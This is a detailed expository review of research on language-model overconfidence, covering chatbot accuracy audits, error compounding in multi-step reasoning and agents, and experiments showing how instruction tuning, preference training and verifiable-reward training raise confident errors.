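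As part of its transparency assessment, the audit judges how chatbots word their uncertainty. It provides no probabilities to compare with accuracy, so it cannot be used to calculate an overconfidence gap. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, says that chatbots answer in the same confident tone whether the answer is correct, outdated or about something that has not happened yet. If so, the tone does not warn users that an answer may be wrong, and the football answers illustrate the problem. A chatbot that alternates between 2022 and 2025 is uncertain in the sense measured by sampling agreement, though changes in its search results could also make its answers vary from day to day.

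In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked said an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests they answer better once someone has published a fact-check. The error count doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong, and claims that need a fact-checker are harder than most questions people ask.

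Other audits also judge how confident an answer looks. A BBC/EBU toolkit for improving answers about the news lists over-confident tone among the faults to look for, and accompanies a study in which 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) covers an audit by the start-up Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI says the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain such errors. That would make polish a sign of likely error, but Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and polished answers may just be longer and contain more claims that could be wrong.

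## Evidence on multi-step reasoning

If each step in a 20-step chain of reasoning has a 98% chance of being right, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time. With ten steps at 95% each, all ten are right about 60% of the time. A model that gave its final answer the same confidence as a single step would be overconfident by 31 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second. These figures assume that errors in different steps are independent and that one wrong step ruins the answer, but real chains often break both assumptions.

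### How errors build up along a chain

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, study questions in which each step depends on the one before. One example asks for the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of *Dune*. They write the chance that the whole chain succeeds as

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right. This formula always holds. The usual shortcut replaces these conditional chances with each step's overall success rate, which is safe only if success so far does not change the chance of further success.

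In practice, errors often cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject may go wrong at several steps of the same question. Clustering puts the errors into fewer chains and leaves more chains without any. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the effect as

chance that both are right = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Two steps that are each right 90% of the time succeed together 81% of the time if they are independent, 85.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 90% if they always fail together. The lowest possible figure is 80%, when the two errors never coincide. For 20 steps at 98%, the possible range is 60% to 98%, so dependence between reliable steps can raise the success rate much more than it can lower it.

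Self-correction also helps. If a model is right on 98% of steps and corrects half of its errors, only 1% of steps end up wrong, and the 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time instead of 67%.

Overconfidence in the individual steps has the opposite effect. If a model is 95% confident in each of ten independent steps but right only 90% of the time, its multiplied confidence is 0.60 and its chance of getting all ten right is 0.35, so a gap of 5 points becomes one of 25. Lin and colleagues observed this in chains of four unrelated questions about mathematics or trivia. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 when they multiplied the confidence values to predict whether all four answers were right. Errors were measurably correlated in only one of the four test conditions, and there the correlation had about a tenth of the effect of the overconfident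 steps.

Multiplying a model's confidence in the facts by its confidence in the reasoning can give a better estimate than asking for a single number. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports results for five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. The models' stated confidence in their answers was mostly above 90%. Multiplying gave lower values, but all five models were still overconfident.

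Confidence measured only at the last step can miss an earlier mistake. Suppose a model has to find the birth year of an engineer's doctoral supervisor. It has a 60% chance of naming the right supervisor and, if it does, a 95% chance of giving the right year, so its answer is right about 57% of the time. But if it names the wrong person, it may still assign a token probability of 0.95 to that person's correct birth year. That is a reasonable estimate of whether the year is right for the person named, but it overstates the chance that the year is right for the actual supervisor.

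### Changing the amount of reasoning

Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting that roughly controls how much reasoning they write before answering. Changing this setting does not change the model's weights, so researchers can use it to measure how longer reasoning affects confidence, separately from the effect of reinforcement learning.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even on many wrong answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher where accuracy was lower, most clearly for Gemini and least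 clearly for Claude.

The researchers could compare low, medium and high reasoning effort only in o3-mini and Claude. More effort improved accuracy and calibration on average across both models and all five datasets. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. Neither changed much on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose considerably more.

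The paper also reports that ECE rose with effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. These figures come only from questions that the models answered wrongly at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the models' mean confidence. The models became more confident in their persistent errors, but a perfectly calibrated model could do the same. For example, a model might give every answer 60% confidence at low effort and get 60% right, then give 70% confidence at high effort and get 70% right. Its ECE on the questions it always gets wrong would then rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

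A plot of all the answers is better evidence of overconfidence than average calibration is. Mei and colleagues found that when models reasoned with more effort, they gave a larger share of their answers with 85% to 100% confidence, but accuracy fell in parts of that range, such as between 90% and 95%. More reasoning can therefore make high confidence less trustworthy even when it improves average calibration.

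Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, conclude that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, but they measure how well models judge experts' confidence rather than the models' confidence in their own answers. They took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them. They count a model as overconfident if it guesses a higher confidence level than the experts assigned.

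One experiment varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. On 300 climate statements, the model's accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% at its best with a small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the early gain could be chance. The model overestimated experts' confidence in the statements by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, in which it guessed how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified possible carcinogens, its overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Both budgets are less than 2% of the maximum, so the increases show only the effect of brief reasoning.

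Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no clear effect of reasoning effort on overconfidence. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Across the nine reasoning models combined, how often the ranges contained the true value did not change significantly between low, medium and high effort, although the ranges became wider relative to the estimates. The comparison is imperfect because models answered different numbers of questions at different effort levels. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% of the questions unanswered at low effort because it used up its budget, but answered all of them at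 high effort.

### Evidence that reasoning reduces overconfidence

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find every solution to problems that have several. In one set of problems, the model had to find every course timetable that satisfies a list of constraints, and in the other, every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. The researchers generated 1,700 problems, worked out all the solutions to each, and compared the model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of solutions it had found.

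Models that reasoned briefly had an ECE above 78 points in every model family. ECE was at least 18 points lower with long reasoning, and fell below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. The open models remained badly overconfident, with an ECE above 56 points. In two of the three families, the short and long conditions used different models: DeepSeek-V3 versus DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini versus o4-mini. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison used the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off and on.

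Guan and colleagues also stopped the long reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. With more rounds of reflection, recall rose and confidence fell. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between families because it follows the same chains as they grow. Confidence plausibly falls in this task because each further solution shows the model that its earlier list was incomplete. A question with one answer may provide no such signal.

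Some of the measured overconfidence may come from an ambiguous question, since confidence could refer to whether the listed solutions are correct or whether the list is complete. A model that lists five of fifty correct timetables may report high confidence because those five are correct. On the number problems, 86% of the solutions that Qwen3-8B listed with long reasoning were correct, but the correct ones made up only 21% of the full set. Confidence of 86% would be accurate for the listed solutions but far too high for the completeness of the list.

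*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than comparable models not trained to reason. It attributes the difference to "slow thinking", which includes considering alternative answers and backtracking from an approach that seems wrong. Three experiments support this explanation.

In reasoning models, confidence became more accurate as the chain of reasoning went on, while ordinary models showed no such trend. This suggests that the better calibration comes at least partly from the written reasoning. Removing different parts of the reasoning showed that considering alternatives and backtracking contributed most to the improvement. However, deleting passages leaves text that the model would not have written, so some of the loss of calibration could come from the unnatural input.

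In the last experiment, ordinary models made similar gains when their prompts included examples of slow thinking. The prompts did not change the trained networks, so differences in training cannot explain this result. But the examples might have taught the models how to report confidence as well as how to reason.

In the LifeEval results from Michael and colleagues, stated confidence also tracked the true probability much more closely in reasoning models than in chat models. The researchers compare this with findings that people become less overconfident when asked to consider why they might be wrong or what information they lack. The comparison is only suggestive because the study did not vary how much any one model reasoned.

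Better accuracy can also reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if confidence doesn't fall. On the law-school logic questions, the four well-calibrated models were more confident than the other seven, but the difference in accuracy was much larger.

### What separates the results

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Standard for judging confidence | Result with more reasoning |
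|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Effort in two models | Whether the answer was right | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Token budget in one model | Labels chosen by experts | Guessed labels too high |
| Hobor and colleagues | Effort in nine models | Whether a 95% range contained the truth | No significant change |
| Guan and colleagues | Short or long reasoning | Share of solutions found | Less overconfident |
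| *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* | Type of model and content of reasoning | Whether the answer was right | Better calibrated |
| Michael and colleagues | Type of model | Whether the answer was right, or its exact probability | Confidence tracked accuracy better |

Most studies with favourable results compare models that reason at length with models that reason little or not at all, while most with neutral or unfavourable results compare different amounts of reasoning in the same model. Both sets of results could be correct if some reasoning helps and further reasoning adds little. But that would not explain why Lacombe and colleagues found worse results as soon as Gemini began to reason.

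A more promising explanation is that reasoning helps when it can produce the missing information. A model can work out the answer to a logic problem or check whether numbers add up to a target, but it cannot work out a birth date it never learned. Longer reasoning about that date may only produce more text that agrees with the first guess, and the model may then treat that text as support. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a similar mechanism, but they tested only 47 questions and their reported ECE was lowest at the longest reasoning budget.

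The contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA fits this explanation, and both results come from the same models, prompts and effort levels. But the two sets also differ in format. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model can compare and eliminate answers, while SimpleQA requires it to supply one.

Search offers another check because it can supply facts that reasoning cannot. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro access to search raised its accuracy on the climate labels from 48.7% to 89.3%. This may exaggerate the value of evidence, since the published IPCC reports print the confidence label at the end of each sentence and the model may have found it there. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search made estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had calculated the statistics the models were estimating from raw data and chosen ones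 that do not appear word for word in published sources, so a search was more likely to find a related figure than the right one.

The content of the reasoning also affects calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to reassess the confidence. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE on three difficult sets, but asking the copy to look for flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. So looking for flaws in its own reasoning can make a model's confidence more accurate even when it cannot work out the fact. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

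None of these studies isolates the effect of a missing fact. A good test would vary a single model's reasoning effort on questions of the same format and similar difficulty. Half of the questions could be worked out, and the other half could be answered only by knowing a fact.

### Agents that act over many steps

In an agent, a language model works toward a goal by choosing an action, such as a search or a command, and reading the result before choosing the next. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for a numerical estimate of their confidence in the current action and of the probability that the whole task would succeed. Some agents had at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one article. Others carried out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

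The table shows the agents' mean forecast of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
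| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts because Gemini usually finished sooner. The evidence from long tasks comes entirely from two small models in one simulation. Averaging over all steps hides how calibration changes during a run. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 combines underconfidence at the start with overconfidence at the end.

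Part of the increase in overconfidence comes from which runs last longest. Successful runs stop when the task is done, so the runs that remain near the limit are mostly failures. An agent that never changed its forecast would look more and more overconfident. Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast changed little, from about 40% early on to at least 42% in the last ten steps. Llama's rose from about 60% to at least 83%, even though its remaining runs were less likely to succeed.

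On ALFWorld, the number of steps already taken predicted failure better than the agents' stated forecasts did. Lin and colleagues found that the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's score below 0.5 means that it tended to give higher forecasts in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step count did, though they were much less well calibrated, and for Qwen2.5-32B there was no reliable difference.

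Both ALFWorld agents were underconfident about their individual steps throughout, even late on, when they were overconfident about the whole task. An action counted as right if it did not lengthen the shortest plan an expert program could find for finishing the task. By this standard, an agent can take 50 right steps and achieve nothing, and roughly a fifth of Qwen's runs without a wrong step still failed. The standard was so easy to meet that an agent might look underconfident because it doubted whether an action was useful.

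These labels can also be used to test whether multiplying step success rates gives the share of runs with no wrong step. For Qwen, the product was 49% after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The product was too low because errors clustered in some runs, as expected. How strongly they clustered depended heavily on what counted as a right step. The correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right was 0.04 under the lenient definition and 0.40 when a step had to make progress.

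The agents often recovered from their first mistake, but seldom early enough to finish the task. Among runs with at least one wrong step, the first came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Stated confidence in the wrong action averaged about 0.85, no lower than either model's usual confidence in a step, so it did not help identify the mistake. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before the mistake. But Qwen completed the task in only 10% of these runs and Llama in 8%, because the detour had used up too many of the 50 steps.

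## Experiments on the stages of training

Many developers release a base model together with the assistant they built from it, so researchers can ask both the same questions. The two share an architecture and a pretraining run, so if the assistant is more overconfident, the cause must be either its post-training or a difference in how the researchers prompted and scored the two models.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of post-training caused a change. Post-training usually combines several stages, each with its own data, and it also teaches the model a chat format and a style of answering. The prompts may differ too, because a base model often needs examples, while an assistant needs only an instruction. Kim and Kang found that a change of prompt alone can greatly change token probability. If an assistant replies with a full sentence, its token probability also depends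 partly on its choice of phrasing.

Comparing versions of a model saved after each stage of training narrows down the cause of its overconfidence. The best test is to train two copies of a model and change only one thing between them, such as the reward, but this is expensive and few studies do it.

### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company plotted how often the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly at each level of token probability. GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards. The plots cover one model and one question format, and they don't separate the effects of the different steps in post-training.

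*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* makes the same comparison for six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It also tests the post-trained model with exactly the same prompt as the base model, without the chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns). The table shows averages over the six models.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated percentage |
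|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

For token probability, post-training raised the ECE by 13 points, and the chat template added fewer than 3. Since the first two conditions use identical text, the 13 points must come from changes to the network. The increase from post-training varied greatly between models. Without the template, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.38 in Gemma 3 4B.

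The errors for stated confidence are larger partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that rates every option highly does badly. Even the base models had an ECE of 0.39 on this test, so a model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still state its confidence inaccurately.

### Confident errors on factual questions

In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions for which the models had to supply the answer themselves. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA, a set of general trivia. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted a wrong answer with confidence of 0.95 or above as a confident error.

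| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Share wrong at 0.95 or above, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as frequent. These ratios exaggerate the change in calibration, because the post-trained models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct confident answers. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, account for this. A calibrated model would get no more than about 5% of its confident answers wrong. The error rate was within that limit for all five base models and far above it for all five post-trained models.

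Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so grading mistakes do not explain the result. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, 68% of the errors came back as the same wrong name, so checking whether sampled answers agree would also have missed many of them. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, a range that covers much of the long tail.

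After post-training, the ECE rose by a factor of up to 15.5, from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo. Higher confidence accounts for only part of that increase, because the model's accuracy also fell, from 57.7% to 47.6%. If the model was then overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose by about 15 points, and the drop in accuracy accounts for the other 10.

However, the preprint's figures conflict. In its main results, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 before post-training to 1,768 after, a 35-fold increase. In a breakdown of the same results by question set, they rise from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues report 38, 23 and 63 confident errors in different places. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises in the breakdown, so even the estimate for Mistral Nemo above is uncertain.

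Both sets of figures change in the same direction. In the breakdown, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 1.3% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 1.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B. It is reasonable to conclude that post-training made these models overconfident on factual questions, but the factors of 10 to 35 need an independent check.

Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without the chat format.

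| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the network account for the "vast majority" of the increase. Their counts do not support this, because most of the increase disappears in two of the three models. But the test does not show that the chat format caused the rest, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The chat prompt told the model to reply with only the name, while the bare prompt contained only the question, so the model was free to answer in a sentence. The base model's prompt had an instruction and two examples. The multiple-choice study kept the text constant, so it is the better guide to what post-training does to the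 network.

### One model at four stages

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published a version after every stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues tested each version, and the base model Llama 3.1 8B on which Tülu 3 was built, on all 22,267 questions. They also measured the entropy of the answer's first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it.

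| Stage | Confident errors | Share wrong at 0.95 or above | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Instruction tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors before the model had received any reward. Preference training then added 363 more, the largest increase of any stage, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added another 231. Answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so length can explain little of the change.

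The stages always came in the same order and each used different data, so the figures show only what each stage added to this model. RLVR might have a larger or smaller effect on a model that had skipped preference training.

A second series, from Mistral-7B to the assistant Zephyr, is much harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning and rose to 655 after preference training. The instruction-tuned version had begun to answer in sentences of about ten tokens, which lowered the geometric mean. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Huang and colleagues point to first-token entropy, which fell at both stages, as a measure that answer length cannot distort. But the first token of a full sentence is often a word like "The", and its entropy doesn't measure the model's confidence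 in the fact.

### How preference training can favour a confident tone

Preference training based on human feedback usually has three steps. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same request. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores replies, to give the preferred replies higher scores. Finally, they train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, but in theory it leads to the same best policy.

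A mild preference among raters for certain-sounding replies can have a strong effect on the assistant, even when the reward model captures that preference accurately. Suppose two replies differ only in that one sounds certain, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives the certain reply a score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of the certain wording by exp(0.41/β). If the assistant sounded certain half the time before training, it will do so 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1.

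Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for such a bias in two models that score replies, one of them trained with DPO. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a confidence score to each reply. When they compared two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, both models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was originally the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse reply had the high confidence score and the better reply had the low one, the models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

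Leng and colleagues then trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy, but it made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the starting models were already instruction-tuned, comparing them with the PPO-trained models isolates the effect of the preference stage, whereas a comparison with a base model would also include the effect of instruction tuning.

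The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores cannot have caused this overconfidence directly, because the prompts for ordinary PPO never asked for a score. More likely, the reward model favoured confident wording in general, and the habit carried over when the researchers later asked for a score. They did not test the wording itself, but they found that correcting the reward model's bias improved calibration, which supports the view that the reward matters.

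There is less direct evidence on human raters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on people working with an AI system. When researchers added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong, people accepted 34% of those statements instead of 59%, and their estimate of how likely the system was to be correct fell by 17 points. Only 36 statements were involved. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty, which were also added to some correct statements, made no significant difference.

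*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is also about how much people rely on a model's answers. Neither study had people say which of two replies they preferred. But if a rater judges replies by how correct they seem, a false statement should score better without a hedge than with one.

Language models now do much of the rating, and developers can tell them to penalise false certainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, instructs AI raters to give the lowest honesty score to replies that are confident but entirely wrong, and the highest to replies that are confident and correct or that are precise about what they are unsure of. This works only if the rater can identify the wrong replies. A rater that has never learned an obscure fact may give the highest score to a confident but false reply about it.

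### A limit on preference training

Huang and colleagues propose that DPO itself causes overconfidence, whatever the raters prefer. For each pair of replies, DPO minimises

−ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, and Δ measures how much the model has shifted its relative probability towards the preferred reply since training began. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the model can always reduce it by favouring the preferred reply still more strongly. The incentive weakens quickly, however. The slope of the loss with respect to βΔ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when βΔ is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. How far real training goes therefore depends on how long it lasts.

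The argument also applies only to the replies in the training pairs. Huang and colleagues assume but do not prove that the same pressure raises confidence in answers to other factual questions.

Their bounded objective caps βΔ, and a pair that reaches the cap has no further effect on training. The cap ranges from 3.8, if the starting model put all its probability on one first token, down to 1.4, if it spread that probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Training on a pair therefore stops when the preference probability that DPO assigns to the better reply reaches 98% in the first case and 80% in the second.

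The researchers further trained the assistant version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs, once with the ordinary objective and once with the bounded one. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO | Bounded objective | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

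The experiment is controlled: the two runs share a starting model and data and differ only in the objective. It shows that ordinary DPO produces many more confident errors with enough training, and that a ceiling prevents most of the increase. But the 35.3% reduction comes from a deliberate stress test of eight passes. After one pass, ordinary DPO had added only 15 errors and the ceiling made little difference.

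The ceiling helped more in another test, which started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. After two passes, the model made 94 confident errors with the bounded objective and 132 with the ordinary one. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO caused no runaway growth, and the ceiling did not help.

The bounded objective also leaves most of the overconfidence in place. After ten passes, Mistral-7B still made at least 15 times as many confident errors as its base model. From the first pass to the tenth, its confident errors fell, but its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363.

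Varying the KL penalty gives further evidence that the objective matters. After one pass of ordinary DPO, Mistral-7B made 1,701 confident errors with β = 0.05, 1,630 with 0.10 and 1,595 with 0.20. This fits the expectation that a weaker penalty allows more drift towards certainty. With the strongest penalty, the model made slightly fewer confident errors than before DPO.

### Confidence growth under verifiable rewards

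Theory predicts that if a model is rewarded only for correctness, its probability for an answer that is right 60% of the time will rise towards 1 when it cannot tell the right cases from the wrong ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, as they trained it this way on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Throughout training, they tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem.

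Mean confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly all answers had almost the same high confidence by the end. The researchers also calculated a version of the ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence grew about half as much as confidence, as one would expect if accuracy also improved during training.

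The mean covers both right and wrong answers, but it implies that the model was also very confident when it was wrong. An overconfidence score of 0.362 is possible only if at least 36% of the answers were wrong. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so with a mean of 0.98 across all answers, the wrong ones must have had a mean confidence of at least 0.94.

Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response. For a long worked solution, this product would normally be far below 0.88, so the figures more likely describe the short final answer. Written working can inflate the token probabilities of that answer, so some of the rise in confidence could come from working that leads more clearly to its conclusion.

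The model was also overconfident before RLVR began, with a score of 0.312. It had already gone through post-training, so in this experiment RLVR added to an existing gap. The evidence comes from one model and one competition with 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself leads to overconfidence. They claim that every policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is true only when there is just one correct response, because a model can divide its probability among several in any way and earn the same reward. In either case, certainty is justified if the model always answers correctly. The harm arises on other questions, as the researchers recognise. A model trained to give near-certain answers to one set of problems will tend to do the same on similar problems, even where a small change in the question has made its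 answer wrong.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Post-training also teaches a model to distinguish its own turns from the user's, and this distinction affects its stated confidence. To measure the effect, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed the same answers to multiple-choice questions in the model's turn and then in the user's, and asked the model for its confidence each time.

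Across six open models, confidence in the model's own turn was higher by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of up to 26% is a difference in percentage points. For stated percentages, the effect ranged from under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the three measures were 8, 11 and 22 points.

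The multiple-choice test is somewhat artificial because the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, though the model had chosen none of them. In ordinary use, the model selects the answer in its turn, so that answer is more likely to be right than an option picked at random, and some extra confidence in it is reasonable. However, confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, though only one option could be right.

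Tests without answer options are more informative. On mathematics problems, common misconceptions and factual questions, the models were again more confident in answers shown as their own than in the same answers shown as the user's. Their average ECE was 6 to 18 points higher for their own answers, depending on the task and the measure. The requests also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" or "the answer"), so the position in the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

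The finding is surprising because models are known to agree too readily with users, which should have raised their confidence in the user's answers. The finding does not show which stage of training creates the effect. A model could learn from instruction tuning alone that text in its own turn is usually right, since the example replies are mostly good.

### Weighing the explanations

The own-answer effect shows that the chat format influences stated confidence, but the format is a weak explanation for the rise in token probability. The format added less than 3 points to the ECE on multiple-choice questions. It also cannot explain why Tülu 3's confident errors rose from 258 to 852, because the model already had its chat format when that rise began.

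Every account includes narrower output distributions. In Tülu 3, first-token entropy fell at each stage as confident errors rose. This narrowing describes how the network became more confident but doesn't explain the cause, and some of it is harmless. For example, a model that has learned to reply with only a name no longer divides its probability among different ways of beginning the answer. Post-training also seems to sharpen probabilities unevenly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a uniform correction fitted on one dataset often fails on another. If post-training had sharpened all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, one such correction would restore calibration everywhere.

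Instruction tuning may also cause overconfidence through the facts it contains. Gekhman and colleagues examined this possibility in 2024. If an example reply gives the birth year of an engineer the base model knows nothing about, training raises the probability of that year, but it may also teach the model to name a year whenever it has no information. Jin and colleagues cite later work in which tuning data interacted with a model's prior knowledge to produce overconfidence. This would explain why confident errors in Tülu 3 quadrupled before any training with rewards. The staged comparison cannot confirm the explanation, because it does not record which of the tuning facts the base model already knew. Training the model to copy a single reference reply to each request could narrow its output distribution in the same way, even if it already knew every fact.

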